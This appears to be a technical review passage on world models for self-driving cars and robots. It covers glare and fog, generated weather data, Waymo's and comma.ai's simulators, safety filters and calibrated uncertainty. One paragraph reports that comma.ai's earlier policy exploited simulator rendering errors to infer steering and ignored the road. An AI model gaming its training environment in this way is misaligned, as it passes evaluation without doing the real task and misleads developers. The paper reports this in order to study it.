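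The quality of the forecast limits the benefit even in ordinary conditions. *Driving on Registers, Reasoning on Risk* (2026) describes a driving planner that rates possible paths against a map of predicted risks, such as the future positions of other vehicles. On a standard driving benchmark, the planner scored 0.9367 without the risk map, 0.9400 with a map predicted from the sensors, and 0.9506 with a map of the true risks. The predicted map therefore achieved about a quarter of the gain from the true map. According to the paper, the main remaining weakness is forecasting moving risks several steps ahead, which glare would make harder.

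### Low collision rates on clean benchmarks

Many papers on world models for driving report large reductions in collisions. For example, *WorldRFT* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a collision rate of 0.05 per cent for its camera-only system on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, compared with 0.30 per cent for an earlier system based on a world model. Such results do not by themselves show that better world models make cars safer in general, or in glare.

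The test does not support the second step. Yang and colleagues did not damage the images, and nuScenes is an open-loop test, in which the system proposes a path and the evaluation checks whether that path would have hit anything in the recording. A late reaction to glare cannot bring the car closer to the vehicle ahead, because the next image comes from the recorded drive whatever path the system proposed. Yang and colleagues describe their second benchmark, NavSim, as closed-loop, but its creators call it a "non-reactive" simulation.

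WorldRFT also uses its world model differently from DreamerV3. During training, it predicts the next latent state from the current one and the planned path, and the prediction error helps it learn useful features. The latent state comes from the current set of camera images. This may well be an efficient way to train a driving system, but it does not carry forward the history a car would need to keep track of a vehicle after the image has turned white. Some of the improvement came from a final round of training that penalised collisions, before which the collision rate was 0.15 per cent.

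Average scores can also hide failures in rare conditions. If glare appears in 1 per cent of test scenes, a system that collides in 5 per cent of those scenes and in no others has an overall collision rate of 0.05 per cent, the same as a system whose collisions are spread evenly across all conditions. If the test contains no glare, the first system gets a perfect score. In the robot-arm tests, policies with nearly equal scores on the original tasks differed widely once the camera moved.

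## Experiments with world models that generate training and test conditions

When recorded drives contain too few examples of glare, fog, floods or other rare conditions, developers can use a world model in the laboratory to generate synthetic camera and lidar data of them. They then train the driving software on this data or test it on them. How well this works depends on how closely the synthetic data resembles what a real sensor would have recorded.

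### How engineers control a video generator

Many current generators are *diffusion models*, networks trained to remove noise that engineers have added to real video. To produce a new frame, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by conditions the engineers supply. For driving, these are usually the car's actions, the layout of the scene and a written description.

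The simulator built by comma.ai, a company that sells a driver-assistance device for ordinary cars, shows how actions enter. According to the company's release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, the simulator starts from two seconds of real video and a planned movement of the car. It predicts the next frame, adds that frame to its input and repeats the process for up to seven seconds. A network can partly ignore a condition, so comma.ai uses a common method to exaggerate its effect. In its usual form, the network makes one prediction with the condition and one without it at each step, and combines them:

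prediction = without + 2 · (with − without)

The video then follows the commanded movements much more closely.

In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) control the layout of scenes from Nvidia's generator by placing lane lines, road edges, traffic lights and a box for each vehicle in a three-dimensional model. They draw this model from the position of the car's front camera to produce a schematic video. An additional network, trained on matching schematic and real videos, makes the generator fill in the scene while preserving the layout. Because the position of every box is known, the generated video in principle comes with correct labels for training a detector.

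Text sets the weather and time of day in the generated clips. A language model rewrites the caption of a real drive for seven conditions, including rain, fog, night and "golden hour", and is told to keep the scene and actions the same. Another network uses the front view to generate the views from the car's other cameras. Finally, a vision-language model checks the clips for objects that vanish or change shape, and it rejected 3 per cent of them.

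For lidar, the generator works on a range map, an image in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. Nvidia's lidar has 128 beams, packed more densely near the horizon, and takes about a tenth of a second to scan a full circle. A car at 25 metres per second moves 2.5 metres in that time. Ren and colleagues had to reproduce both the uneven beam spacing and the scan time, because their range maps otherwise contained false points.

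The lidar generator can work from either the same layout as the video or three of the camera images. The choice matters when glare in the camera image hides something a real lidar would still detect, such as a lorry. A generator that works from the layout can include the lorry in the scan, but one that works from the images has no sign of it and will probably produce an empty road. Fusion software trained on glare images paired with such empty scans would wrongly learn that lidar fails whenever the camera does.

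### Waymo's demonstrations

In February 2026, Waymo introduced a generative model for its simulator that builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that produces interactive three-dimensional environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data like that from its own cars. Waymo reasons that its fleet has never recorded most rare events, but a model trained more broadly may be able to depict them.

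Waymo's engineers can control the generator with driving actions, layout and text. They can send the car along a different route through a recorded scene, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into an estimate of what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded.

The published scenes are demonstrations, and include snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado, an elephant, and a suburban cul-de-sac under stagnant flood water with furniture floating in it. Waymo gives no measured comparison between generated and real sensor data, and no results for driving software trained or tested on the scenes. It also claims, without figures, that the video stays realistic on routes far from the recorded one and that a more efficient version needs much less computing. The lidar data for the tornado would be particularly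 hard to check, since presumably none of these lidars has recorded a real one.

Two months later, Waymo's cars encountered real floods. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that an unoccupied car had to be pulled from high water in San Antonio on 4 April. A second incident followed there on 20 April. Waymo later recalled 3,791 cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

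Waymo's announcement leaves open whether the company had used simulated floods to train or test its driving software. The incidents are evidence about the method only if it had, and even then the details would matter, because the demonstration has standing water in a cul-de-sac and the recall concerns faster roads. The software could also learn from a realistic-looking flood that slowing down is enough, unless the simulator makes the car stall or float when it drives into the water.

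### Measured gains in rain, fog and darkness

Ren and colleagues measured whether generated weather helps. Their generator was trained on about 20,000 hours of real driving, selected for a suitable mix of weather, lighting and traffic. In the main experiment, they trained a network to find lane lines with a single camera, using 2,000 real clips. They trained a second version of the network on the same clips plus an equal number of generated clips in each round of training, drawn from a larger pool that showed the same drives in different weather. They tested both versions on 2,800 other real clips.

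A standard image-editing library that imitates rain, fog and darkness by changing pixels directly served as a comparison. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the network misses lines or detects ones that aren't there.

| Training data | All conditions | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Real clips and edited images | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
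| Real and generated clips | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

Generated clips raised the score by about 10 per cent in rain and 9 per cent in fog, compared with 6 per cent across all conditions. This is good evidence that generated weather can improve perception on real roads. However, the simple edits alone produced slightly more than half of the gain in rain and fog. The results also include no measure of how much scores vary between training runs, so small differences may mean little.

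The benefit shrank as real data increased. With 20,000 real clips instead of 2,000, the gain in fog was only 2.4 per cent. Ren and colleagues attribute this to saturation and expect more varied generated clips to help further. Generated clips of fog may also simply be less useful to a developer who already has many real clips of fog.

Vehicle detection followed a similar pattern. With one camera and 2,000 real clips, adding an equal number of generated ones raised the average precision in fog from 0.265 to 0.308. With 20,000 real clips, it rose from 0.418 to 0.442. But adding more generated clips did not always help. With six cameras and 2,000 real clips, adding half as many generated clips raised the score from 0.320 to 0.328, while adding an equal number lowered it to 0.317.

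The evidence for lidar is weaker. Generated scans raised the overall detection score from 0.240 to 0.250 with 1,000 real clips and from 0.289 to 0.297 with 2,000. The gains came from buses and trucks, while the score for cars fell slightly. Ren and colleagues show that their generated scans are missing more points when the text prompt specifies rain, as real scans can be on wet surfaces, but they do not report separate lidar detection scores for rain or fog.

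There is no result for the car in the sun either. One of the seven text conditions is golden hour, with long shadows, but the published scores cover only rain, fog and night. Even a golden hour score might not show what happens when the sun blinds the camera, because the generator could produce a low sun that leaves every vehicle clearly visible.

### Fog that works only in simulation

Other experiments have found almost no benefit on real roads. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, added fog to 270,000 of Waymo's clear-weather images. They used a physical formula instead of a world model, which gives exact control over visibility. For an object at distance d and a visibility of V, the formula mixes the clear image with the brightness of the fog:

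foggy pixel = t · clear pixel + (1 − t) · fog brightness, where t = 0.05^(d/V)

At a visibility of 150 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps 37 per cent of its contrast. A separate network estimates the distance of every pixel.

Mohamed and Huang trained one detector on the clear images, another on images of fog with a visibility of 150 metres, and a third on images of fog at five densities, with visibility ranging from 50 to 300 metres. They tested all three on images with added fog and then on 1,140 images of real fog. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1.

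| Training images | Test on added fog (150 m) | Test on real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.264 | 0.065 |
| Fog at one density | 0.319 | 0.063 |
| Fog at five densities | 0.319 | 0.059 |

Training on fog improved the score by 21 per cent when the test used the same kind of fog. On real fog, the detector trained without fog did slightly better than the other two. Results obtained only on generated weather therefore call for caution. For instance, *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) adds fog of four densities to Waymo's recordings and reports that detectors found about 15 per cent more of the objects, but that gain may not hold in real fog.

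The comparison is somewhat biased against the artificial fog, because the real images came from a different region and data set. All three scores on the real images are very low, so the change of camera and surroundings probably lowered them much more than the fog did. A detector trained on roughly 800 of the real foggy images reached 0.255.

Mohamed and Huang next trained on the artificial fog first and then on the real images. With the usual settings, this gave 0.245 and 0.249, slightly worse than the 0.255 from real images alone. When they made each training adjustment ten times larger, the scores rose to 0.257 and 0.261. Fog from an older method did best, at 0.267. These gains are small, and some of the improvement may be due to the larger adjustments, since the baseline used the usual settings. They also found the best setting by comparing scores on the test set, which had only about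 170 images.

When 22 people compared pairs of foggy images, one made with the new method and one with the older one, they found the new fog more realistic in 93 per cent of 440 comparisons. Yet in a controlled comparison, detectors trained on either kind of fog did about equally well on real fog. People judge realism by colour and overall consistency, while a detector uses edges and textures that people may barely notice. Impressive videos, including Waymo's of floods, are therefore weak evidence that a generator is useful for training.

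Nvidia's generated weather most likely helped on real roads because the generator had trained on real footage of bad weather from the company's own test cars, and the test clips came from the same source. The detectors also trained on real and generated clips together. A generator cannot add information about how fog affects a camera beyond what its own training supplied, but it can transfer that information from a large body of unlabeled footage to scenes where the position of every vehicle is known. This is useful because labels are the expensive part of the training data.

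This explanation also fits a result for lidar. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding simulated fog to real lidar scans improved detection on real foggy drives. The simulation reproduced both the weakened echoes and the false echoes that fog causes.

If the explanation is right, generated data should help most with conditions that are rare in real recordings, but the generator has learned least about those conditions. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that generative models often struggle to produce rare events realistically, and their answer is to train on more video. Internet video may show plenty of floods, but it contains very little footage of them from a particular car's camera and no data from its lidar.

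Unlike a physical formula, generators can also invent or erase objects, which makes the labels wrong. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) reduce this error by blending each generated image with its clear original. The blending keeps the vehicles in place, but it could be counterproductive for glare because it might restore outlines that a blinded camera would have lost.

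### A driving policy trained in a learned simulator

The generated clips described so far trained detectors, but a driving policy can also learn to drive inside the simulator, in closed loop. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how comma.ai does this. *openpilot 0.11* presents the first version of the company's software whose driving policy learned entirely from video and plans generated by a world model. *comma.ai openpilot*, an unofficial account by kvynlim, gives the release date as 17 March 2026.

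The company's previous simulator took recorded images, estimated the distance of each pixel and redrew the scene from a slightly different position. According to the companion post to *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, other drivers could not react to the car, reflections and lights looked wrong at night, and the view could usually shift by less than 4 metres before errors became obvious. The policy also learned to exploit the visual errors. Their size depended on how far the simulated car was from its recorded path, so the policy could infer the correct steering from them instead of from the road.

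comma.ai trained its learned simulator on about 42,000 hours of driving video. During each simulated drive, the simulator also receives video from slightly later in the original recording, which shows where the car should end up. It can therefore generate a sensible correction from any position the driving policy has reached. The policy, a much smaller network with two seconds of memory, learns to reproduce these corrections. During training, comma.ai adds delays and errors to the policy's steering, acceleration and braking.

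Policies trained in this way drive real cars, with a person supervising. comma.ai reports that users of its development version now choose the mode in which the network controls speed more often than the older cruise control. In simulation, the policy settles at a reasonable motorway speed more reliably than earlier versions did. These results suggest that a policy can transfer from a learned simulator to the road, but user preference does not measure crash rates, and people who install a development version may be unusually keen on new features.

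The company expects the cheating to disappear as long as the policy is smaller than the simulator. That is plausible but unproven. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) also names model bias as a weakness of this kind of training. The company tracks the quality of its simulated images with a score for how similar two pictures look. Mohamed and Huang's results suggest that such a score may miss what the policy relies on.

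None of the published disturbances involves glare, fog or a dirty lens. The simulator also compresses each pair of camera images from almost 197,000 numbers to about 16,000, which might lose faint details such as the outline of a vehicle in haze. The software keeps a separate detector for the car ahead as a fallback, so it does not depend entirely on the policy that learned in simulation. The policy has two seconds of memory, about as long as the last sighting of a vehicle stays useful in glare, but it is not known whether the policy uses its memory that way.

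### Learning caution from generated glare

Even a perfect generator could not teach a detector to find a vehicle that has left no trace in the image. Mohamed and Huang kept the original labels when they added fog. At their lowest visibility of 50 metres, a car 100 metres away keeps 0.25 per cent of its contrast, less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. The label still marks the car, so the detector can score well only by learning where cars tend to be, as the driving models in the black-image test had done. If the detector then reports a car where cars usually are, the rest of the software may treat that guess as a measurement.

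A policy can learn to slow down when the image is poor, but whether it does depends on what the training rewards. Suppose a generator produces many scenes in which glare hides the lead vehicle, and in 1 out of 20 of them that vehicle brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared. The images look the same whether or not it brakes. In the original drives, the human drivers could see the vehicle, so they braked only when it did. A policy trained to imitate them by minimising squared error will learn the average response, a deceleration of 0.3 metres per second squared in every scene, which is too little to prevent the collisions.

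Suppose the policy instead learns from consequences, using the same generated glare and the earlier losses of 1 for slowing needlessly and 100 for a collision. The expected loss is 5 for holding speed and 0.95 for slowing down, so the policy learns to slow down in every scene.

In Nvidia's driving experiment, Ren and colleagues trained a policy by imitation to predict the car's path over the next five seconds, using up to three generated clips for every real one. Adding generated clips to 135,000 real ones reduced the average error from 1.026 to 0.976. Adding a small number of generated clips of pedestrians, cyclists and sharp left turns also improved predictions in those situations, while leaving the overall result almost unchanged.

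However, each generated clip kept the path of the original drive. When the text prompt changed a sunny road into a foggy one, the speed treated as correct was still the one the driver had chosen in the sun. The method may well teach a policy to recognise the road in any weather, but it could also teach it to drive through fog as if the air were clear. The test was open-loop, so it would not show whether this led to crashes.

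Closed-loop generators, such as the one *NVIDIA OmniDreams* introduces, let a driving policy learn from the consequences of its actions. To teach caution in glare, such a simulator has to keep track of a hidden vehicle while no image shows it, so that the vehicle later reappears in the right place or the car hits it. Storing the layout separately from the video makes this possible. A simulator that predicts each frame only from a few earlier ones may lose the vehicle if the glare lasts long enough, and a policy trained in it would learn that vehicles hidden by glare sometimes disappear.

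## Tests of the world model's own errors

A world model inside a car can lose track of a hidden vehicle, just as a simulator can, and the car may then accelerate with more confidence than it would without a model. Researchers have looked for such errors mainly with robot arms, where mistakes do little damage, such as burning wax or spilling rice.

### Wax that looks safe

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studied hazards that a robot's camera cannot detect directly. In one task, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. One world model learned from colour images alone, and another from colour and infrared images, which show temperature.

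The robot's default action was to leave the pan where it was. A *safety filter* overrode this action when the world model predicted danger. It used a safety value V for each latent state z:

V(z) = min( m(z), max V(z′) ), with the maximum over all actions

Here m(z) is a learned safety margin, which is negative once a failure has happened, and z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after an action. V is therefore the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as well as possible from now on. When V approaches zero, the filter switches to the action with the highest predicted value.

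The robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it used both kinds of image, but in 3 of 20 when it used colour images alone.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the latent state contained the missing fact by estimating the state's mutual information with the label "safe" or "unsafe". They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output and calculated what share of the uncertainty about the label it removed. This gives a lower bound, because a better classifier might extract more. The share was 0.22 for colour images, 0.80 for infrared and 0.85 for both. Ordinary accuracy would have made this difference look much smaller. The classifier was right 87 per cent of the time with colour images, but mostly because most of the images were safe. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, its accuracy was 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

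In predictions 16 steps long, the colour-only model also wrongly forecast overheating in 15 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for the model with infrared. In one recorded lift, the colour-only model predicted that raising the pan, which is the remedy, would lead to overheating. If the model predicts danger whether the pan is lifted or left in place, the filter cannot identify lifting as the safer action, which probably explains most of the failures.

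Kim and colleagues then trained a third model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. With this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without using an infrared camera. The latent state still didn't capture the temperature, and its share of information was only 0.15. The data-processing inequality would suggest this result, since the input was still only colour images. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan makes overheating less likely, but it couldn't tell how hot the wax was. It therefore intervened earlier than the model with infrared input, and at much more variable temperatures.

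A carmaker could do something similar by recording radar on its test cars and leaving it off the cars it sells. The world model might learn from the recordings that slowing down in glare reduces the danger, but they would not show whether glare is hiding a vehicle from a customer's car at a given moment.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the second task, the arm had to tilt an opaque bottle, either empty or filled with rice, without spilling. A camera shows a spill once it has happened, so colour images removed 96 per cent of the uncertainty about the current label, but they don't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. Kim and colleagues call this a *prediction gap* and the wax problem an *estimation gap*.

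In 50 trials with a full bottle and no filter, each model predicted the probability of a spill just before one occurred. The colour-only model put it below 0.2 in more than half of the trials. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the robot's finger did so in only one.

Half the bottles in the training data were empty, so a model that cannot tell full from empty should give a steep pour roughly an even chance of a spill. This model's predictions below 0.2 suggest that it also failed to account for its uncertainty, although the training data included gentler movements that might not have spilled anything. Without touch, the model could not have detected whether a bottle was full, but it might still have been able to reflect that uncertainty in its predictions.

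### Planning for the worst plausible outcome

One response is to plan for several possible next states instead of the expected one. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) build a set of alternatives to the model's prediction. Each alternative must have a Kullback–Leibler divergence from that prediction below a limit, and must rarely lead to latent states unlike those in the training data. Without the second condition, a search for the worst case would find physically absurd futures.

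They set both limits with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that takes a threshold from the model's errors on held-out recordings. For a tolerance of 1 per cent, the threshold is roughly the largest error that 99 per cent of the recordings stay below. The safety value then becomes

V(z) = min( m(z), max min V(z′) ), with the maximum over actions and the minimum over predictions in F

where V(z′) is an average over the next states that a prediction allows. One network learns to find the worst prediction in the set while another learns the action that does best against it.

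In their test of partial observability, Seo and Bajcsy simulated an arm that had to tilt one block so that a second slid off it onto a third. Friction and mass stayed fixed, so the remaining uncertainty came from the model's own approximations and from small differences in angle and position that were barely visible in the images. They tested the filters with two task policies, one based on DreamerV3 and one trained on successful demonstrations.

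| Safety filter | Success, DreamerV3 | Failure, DreamerV3 | Success, demonstrations | Failure, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 56% | 47% | 51% |
| Expected outcome | 60% | 39% | 57% | 35% |
| Worst of several random samples | 34% | 54% | 28% | 66% |
| Worst case in the calibrated set | 81% | 18% | 66% | 25% |
| Worst case without the exclusion of absurd futures | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

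The calibrated filter did best with both policies. The version in the last row avoided every failure but never completed the task, because almost any action can look disastrous when the search is allowed to include impossible futures.

On a real robot that served a fried egg from a spatula, planning against the calibrated set reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent in one experiment. In another, with 20 trials per method, it raised the success rate from 35 to 70 per cent.

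The protection holds only if the real next state lies inside the calibrated set. That assumption is reasonable when the hidden fact is a block's exact angle, but much less safe when the camera is blinded. If the encoder turns a white frame into the latent state for an empty road, the set will contain slightly different empty roads and probably no road with a vehicle 20 metres ahead. Seo and Bajcsy also acknowledge that their search cannot find outcomes the world model never learned to represent.

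### Recognising unfamiliar states

A world model's predictions can look normal even in situations its training data did not cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose world model was trained without any data from inside a hazardous area. When the predicted path reached the hazard, the next predicted image showed the car in a safe place elsewhere. A safety filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive into the hazard.

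The researchers estimated the model's epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between several small networks that predict the next latent state:

u = spread of all the predictions combined − average spread of each network's prediction

Subtracting the average spread removes aleatoric uncertainty, on which the networks agree. The filter treats any action whose u exceeds a calibrated threshold as a failure in itself, so it steers the machine away from unfamiliar states before the machine reaches them.

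The measure needs to cover the whole step, including the action, because the predicted image after the impossible jump shows an ordinary car in an ordinary place. In one test with the simulated car, checking the predicted state alone identified only 56 per cent of unsafe states, compared with 95 per cent for the disagreement measure.

In a harder simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The results come from 1,000 starting positions.

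| Safety filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ignores uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Avoids all uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Avoids disagreement only | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Separating the two types of uncertainty clearly helped here, since the filter that avoided all uncertainty had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. However, Young's proof about disagreement between networks, described at the start, also applies to this kind of measure, which can fall to zero while the ignorance remains. Seo and colleagues themselves note that predictions can be wrong even in states that count as familiar.

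A planner can miss rare outcomes even in familiar states. In the earlier example, the vehicle hidden by glare brakes hard in 1 out of 20 scenes. A planner that samples ten futures from a perfect world model will miss this outcome 60 per cent of the time, and needs 59 samples for a 95 per cent chance of including it. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for such futures deliberately. It adjusts a video generator's starting noise until a vision-language model detects a specified event, such as a collision, in the video. It also keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, to stop the generator from producing impossible scenes.

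This raised the share of critical outcomes that the world model revealed from 54 to 94 per cent. A robot policy that used these predictions also improved its success rate from 39 to 71 per cent, so the search was evidently still distinguishing good actions from bad ones. The high share alone would not show this, because predicting disaster everywhere could also produce it.

### How errors grow during a prediction

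Errors also build up over a rollout, because each prediction is the input for the next. Suppose each step adds a new error of size e and multiplies the existing error by a factor L. After k steps the total error is

e · (L^k − 1) / (L − 1)

or simply k · e if L is 1. The table shows three models that all have an error of 1 centimetre after one step and predict ten steps per second.

| Effect of each step on existing errors | Error after 2 seconds | After 5 seconds |
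|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them by 10 per cent | 9 cm | 10 cm |
| Leaves them unchanged | 20 cm | 50 cm |
| Enlarges them by 10 per cent | 57 cm | 11.6 m |

These models would score equally well on a test of single-step predictions. Errors tend to shrink when something pulls the system back to a known state, as lane-keeping does with a car's sideways position. They grow when a small difference decides what happens next, such as whether another driver brakes or pulls out.

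A blinded car gets no useful observations to correct these errors, so it depends on long predictions, which are the least reliable. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) lists drift over long predictions among the main unsolved problems of driving models. Another survey, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), warns that small errors can make control fail when a robot repeatedly acts on its predictions.

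Planning makes the problem worse because a planner picks the action with the best predicted result, and that prediction may be best only because of an error in the model. Suppose ten actions are equally good and the model's errors in rating them are independent and normally distributed around zero. On average, the chosen action's rating will be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of those errors. With 100 actions, it will be too high by about 2.5. A planner that compares more actions can therefore overestimate its chosen action by more, even with the same world model.

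### Objects that vanish or jump

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied such errors in a world model that had learned from about 20 million frames of video covering 200 simulated tasks. They distinguish three kinds:

- The encoder misrepresents the scene before any prediction starts. For example, it reconstructs an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a different maze from the training data.
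- The prediction ignores the robot's action, so the video would look much the same whatever the robot did.
- Something impossible happens during the prediction, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in the video game Pong.

The first kind makes it more plausible that an encoder could turn a white frame into an empty road.

On ten tasks missing from the training data, the model's predictions had roughly 17 times the squared error of simply repeating the last image, a difference of 12.4 decibels. After further training on 50 runs of each task, the predictions were better than a repeated image, by 3.9 decibels if people had controlled the robot in those runs but by only 0.7 if it had received no commands. Hansen and Wang conclude that these errors come mainly from gaps in the training data. That fits their simulated tasks, but more colour images of hot wax would not have shown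 its temperature.

They also tested three warning signals: how much a predicted latent state changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes it again, how much the prediction still changes during its final refinement steps, and how much it varies with the random starting noise. Each had an absolute correlation of about 0.80 with the actual error across 9,000 short sequences. This is good enough to find situations where a model needs more data, but it does not establish how many dangerous predictions a given threshold would miss.

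An error score averaged over a whole image can miss an object that has vanished from the prediction. A car 30 metres ahead fills less than half a per cent of a high-definition image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, so a prediction that leaves out the car but gets everything else right is still more than 99 per cent correct. *MEND* (2026) therefore scores each patch of a predicted scene separately. It reports that errors are local and become more concentrated as they grow, which makes it possible to correct the suspect patches and keep the rest.

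A world model can get motion wrong even when it gets a scene's depth right. In *ProWorld* (2026), the robot world model Ctrl-World scored 93 for depth accuracy in its videos but only 48 for trajectory accuracy. The two scores measure different things, so the gap is only a rough indication that the model is worse at motion than at depth.

### Realistic video and poor decisions

*World-in-World* (2025) tested whether world models that generate more realistic video are more useful to agents. It let agents use different world models to plan in closed loop and counted how often they completed their tasks. Visual quality did not guarantee success, and correct responses to the agent's actions mattered more. Further training on recorded actions and their results also helped more than switching to a better video generator. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) treats this finding as a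 challenge to the assumption that a better video score means a better simulator.

*WorldArena* (2026) found a similar split. Commercial video generators scored highest on visual quality, while models built for robots did better on structure and physical interaction. The generators' scenes tended to drift from the intended task while still looking good.

Open-loop accuracy can be just as misleading. Suppose one model's estimate of the gap to the next vehicle is always wrong by 2 metres. A second model is exact in 99 per cent of scenes but misses a vehicle 30 metres ahead in the rest, which we can count as a 30-metre error. The second model scores far better on open-loop accuracy because its average error is 0.3 metres. But a car can allow for a 2-metre error by keeping a slightly larger gap, whereas no sensible increase in the gap would make up for missing a vehicle entirely.

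*ProWorld* uses a measure closer to decisions, comparing a robot policy's success rate inside the generated video with its success rate on a real robot. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, the correlation between the two rates was 0.95 for ProWorld, 0.67 for Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World.

Predictions can be dangerously biased even with this high a correlation. When the model was trained without recordings of failures, the line fitted to its results predicted a 26 per cent success rate for a policy that really succeeded 10 per cent of the time. Adding failures to the training data lowered the prediction to 19 per cent but hardly changed the correlation, which had been 0.93. The model therefore ranked policies well in both cases but was too optimistic about the bad ones. Training mostly on successful driving could easily have the same effect.

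### Calibration under real sensor faults

A world model's mistakes may be tolerable if it also signals when its predictions are uncertain, and the results above support this to some extent. Uncertainty estimates reduced failures in the block and egg tasks, where the training data included examples of failure. In one test with the simulated car, the disagreement measure also detected a hazard that was absent from the training data.

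However, the conformal prediction guarantees behind these estimates hold only if the new situation comes from the same distribution as the held-out recordings. A threshold from clear-weather driving therefore carries no guarantee in glare. Even if the recordings include glare, the guarantee covers only the average across all runs. If glare occurs in 1 per cent of runs and the tolerance is 1 per cent, every run in glare could fall outside the calibrated set without violating the guarantee. Seo and Bajcsy warn that their search for bad outcomes may weaken the guarantee further, because it deliberately moves the predictions away from the calibration data.

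An engineer could calibrate separately for glare. With N recorded runs, the method cannot guarantee a tolerance smaller than 1/(N + 1), so a tolerance of 1 per cent requires at least 99 runs in glare, and 0.1 per cent requires at least 999. Fog, spray and a dirty lens would each need their own set. A large fleet could collect these, but combinations of faults would multiply the number of runs needed.

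The size of the calibrated set matters a lot. Seo and Bajcsy varied it in tests on a simulated car that random disturbances pushed off course.

| Limit on the divergence | Safe states judged unsafe | Unsafe states judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated value | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Calibrated value | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Twice the calibrated value | 73.3% | 0.7% |

If glare changes the typical error by a factor of two, a limit that worked well in clear air could therefore be badly wrong.

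The uncertainty estimate can also miss the encoder's errors, because the networks that measure disagreement receive only the latent state. If the encoder encodes a white frame as an empty road, their predictions of what happens next may all agree. Surprise-based rejection is better able to catch this error because it compares the image itself with what the model can reconstruct.

There is little direct evidence on whether these estimates can detect flawed sensor input. The filter that avoids disagreement assumes that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear during operation, and Seo and colleagues recommend a separate monitor for such cases. Hansen and Wang say it is an open question whether their findings hold for real robots with noisy sensors and partial observability. It would be premature to rely on any of these estimates to detect when the sun has blinded a car's cameras.

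### The price of caution

Kim and colleagues measured the drawbacks of caution in the rice task. They used 50 recorded spills to set a threshold that should let about 12 per cent of spills through, then tested the robot 50 times with full bottles and 50 times with empty ones.

| World model | Poured from a full bottle | Poured from an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour images only | 14% | 18% |
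| Colour images and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration worked as intended, since both versions spilled at close to the target rate. But the colour-only robot avoided spills mainly by refusing to pour from nearly every bottle. It refused with 82 per cent of the empty bottles, where pouring was harmless, which was almost as often as it refused with full ones. Adding touch cut these needless refusals to 40 per cent without increasing spills.

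Even rare false alarms add up across a fleet. If a threshold flags 1 per cent of ordinary trips and each taxi makes 40 trips a day, 1,000 taxis will have 400 needless interventions daily. These interventions can themselves obstruct traffic, as happened when Waymo's confirmation requests backed up in San Francisco.

The right response also depends on how dangerous the response itself is. With the earlier losses of 1 for slowing needlessly and 100 for a collision, a car should slow down if the probability of a vehicle ahead is above about 1 per cent. If its only option were to stop in a fast lane, with a loss of, say, 10 for stopping needlessly, the threshold would rise to about 9 per cent. An uncertain car can therefore justifiably slow down on much weaker evidence than it needs for a full stop, provided it starts early enough for slowing to help.
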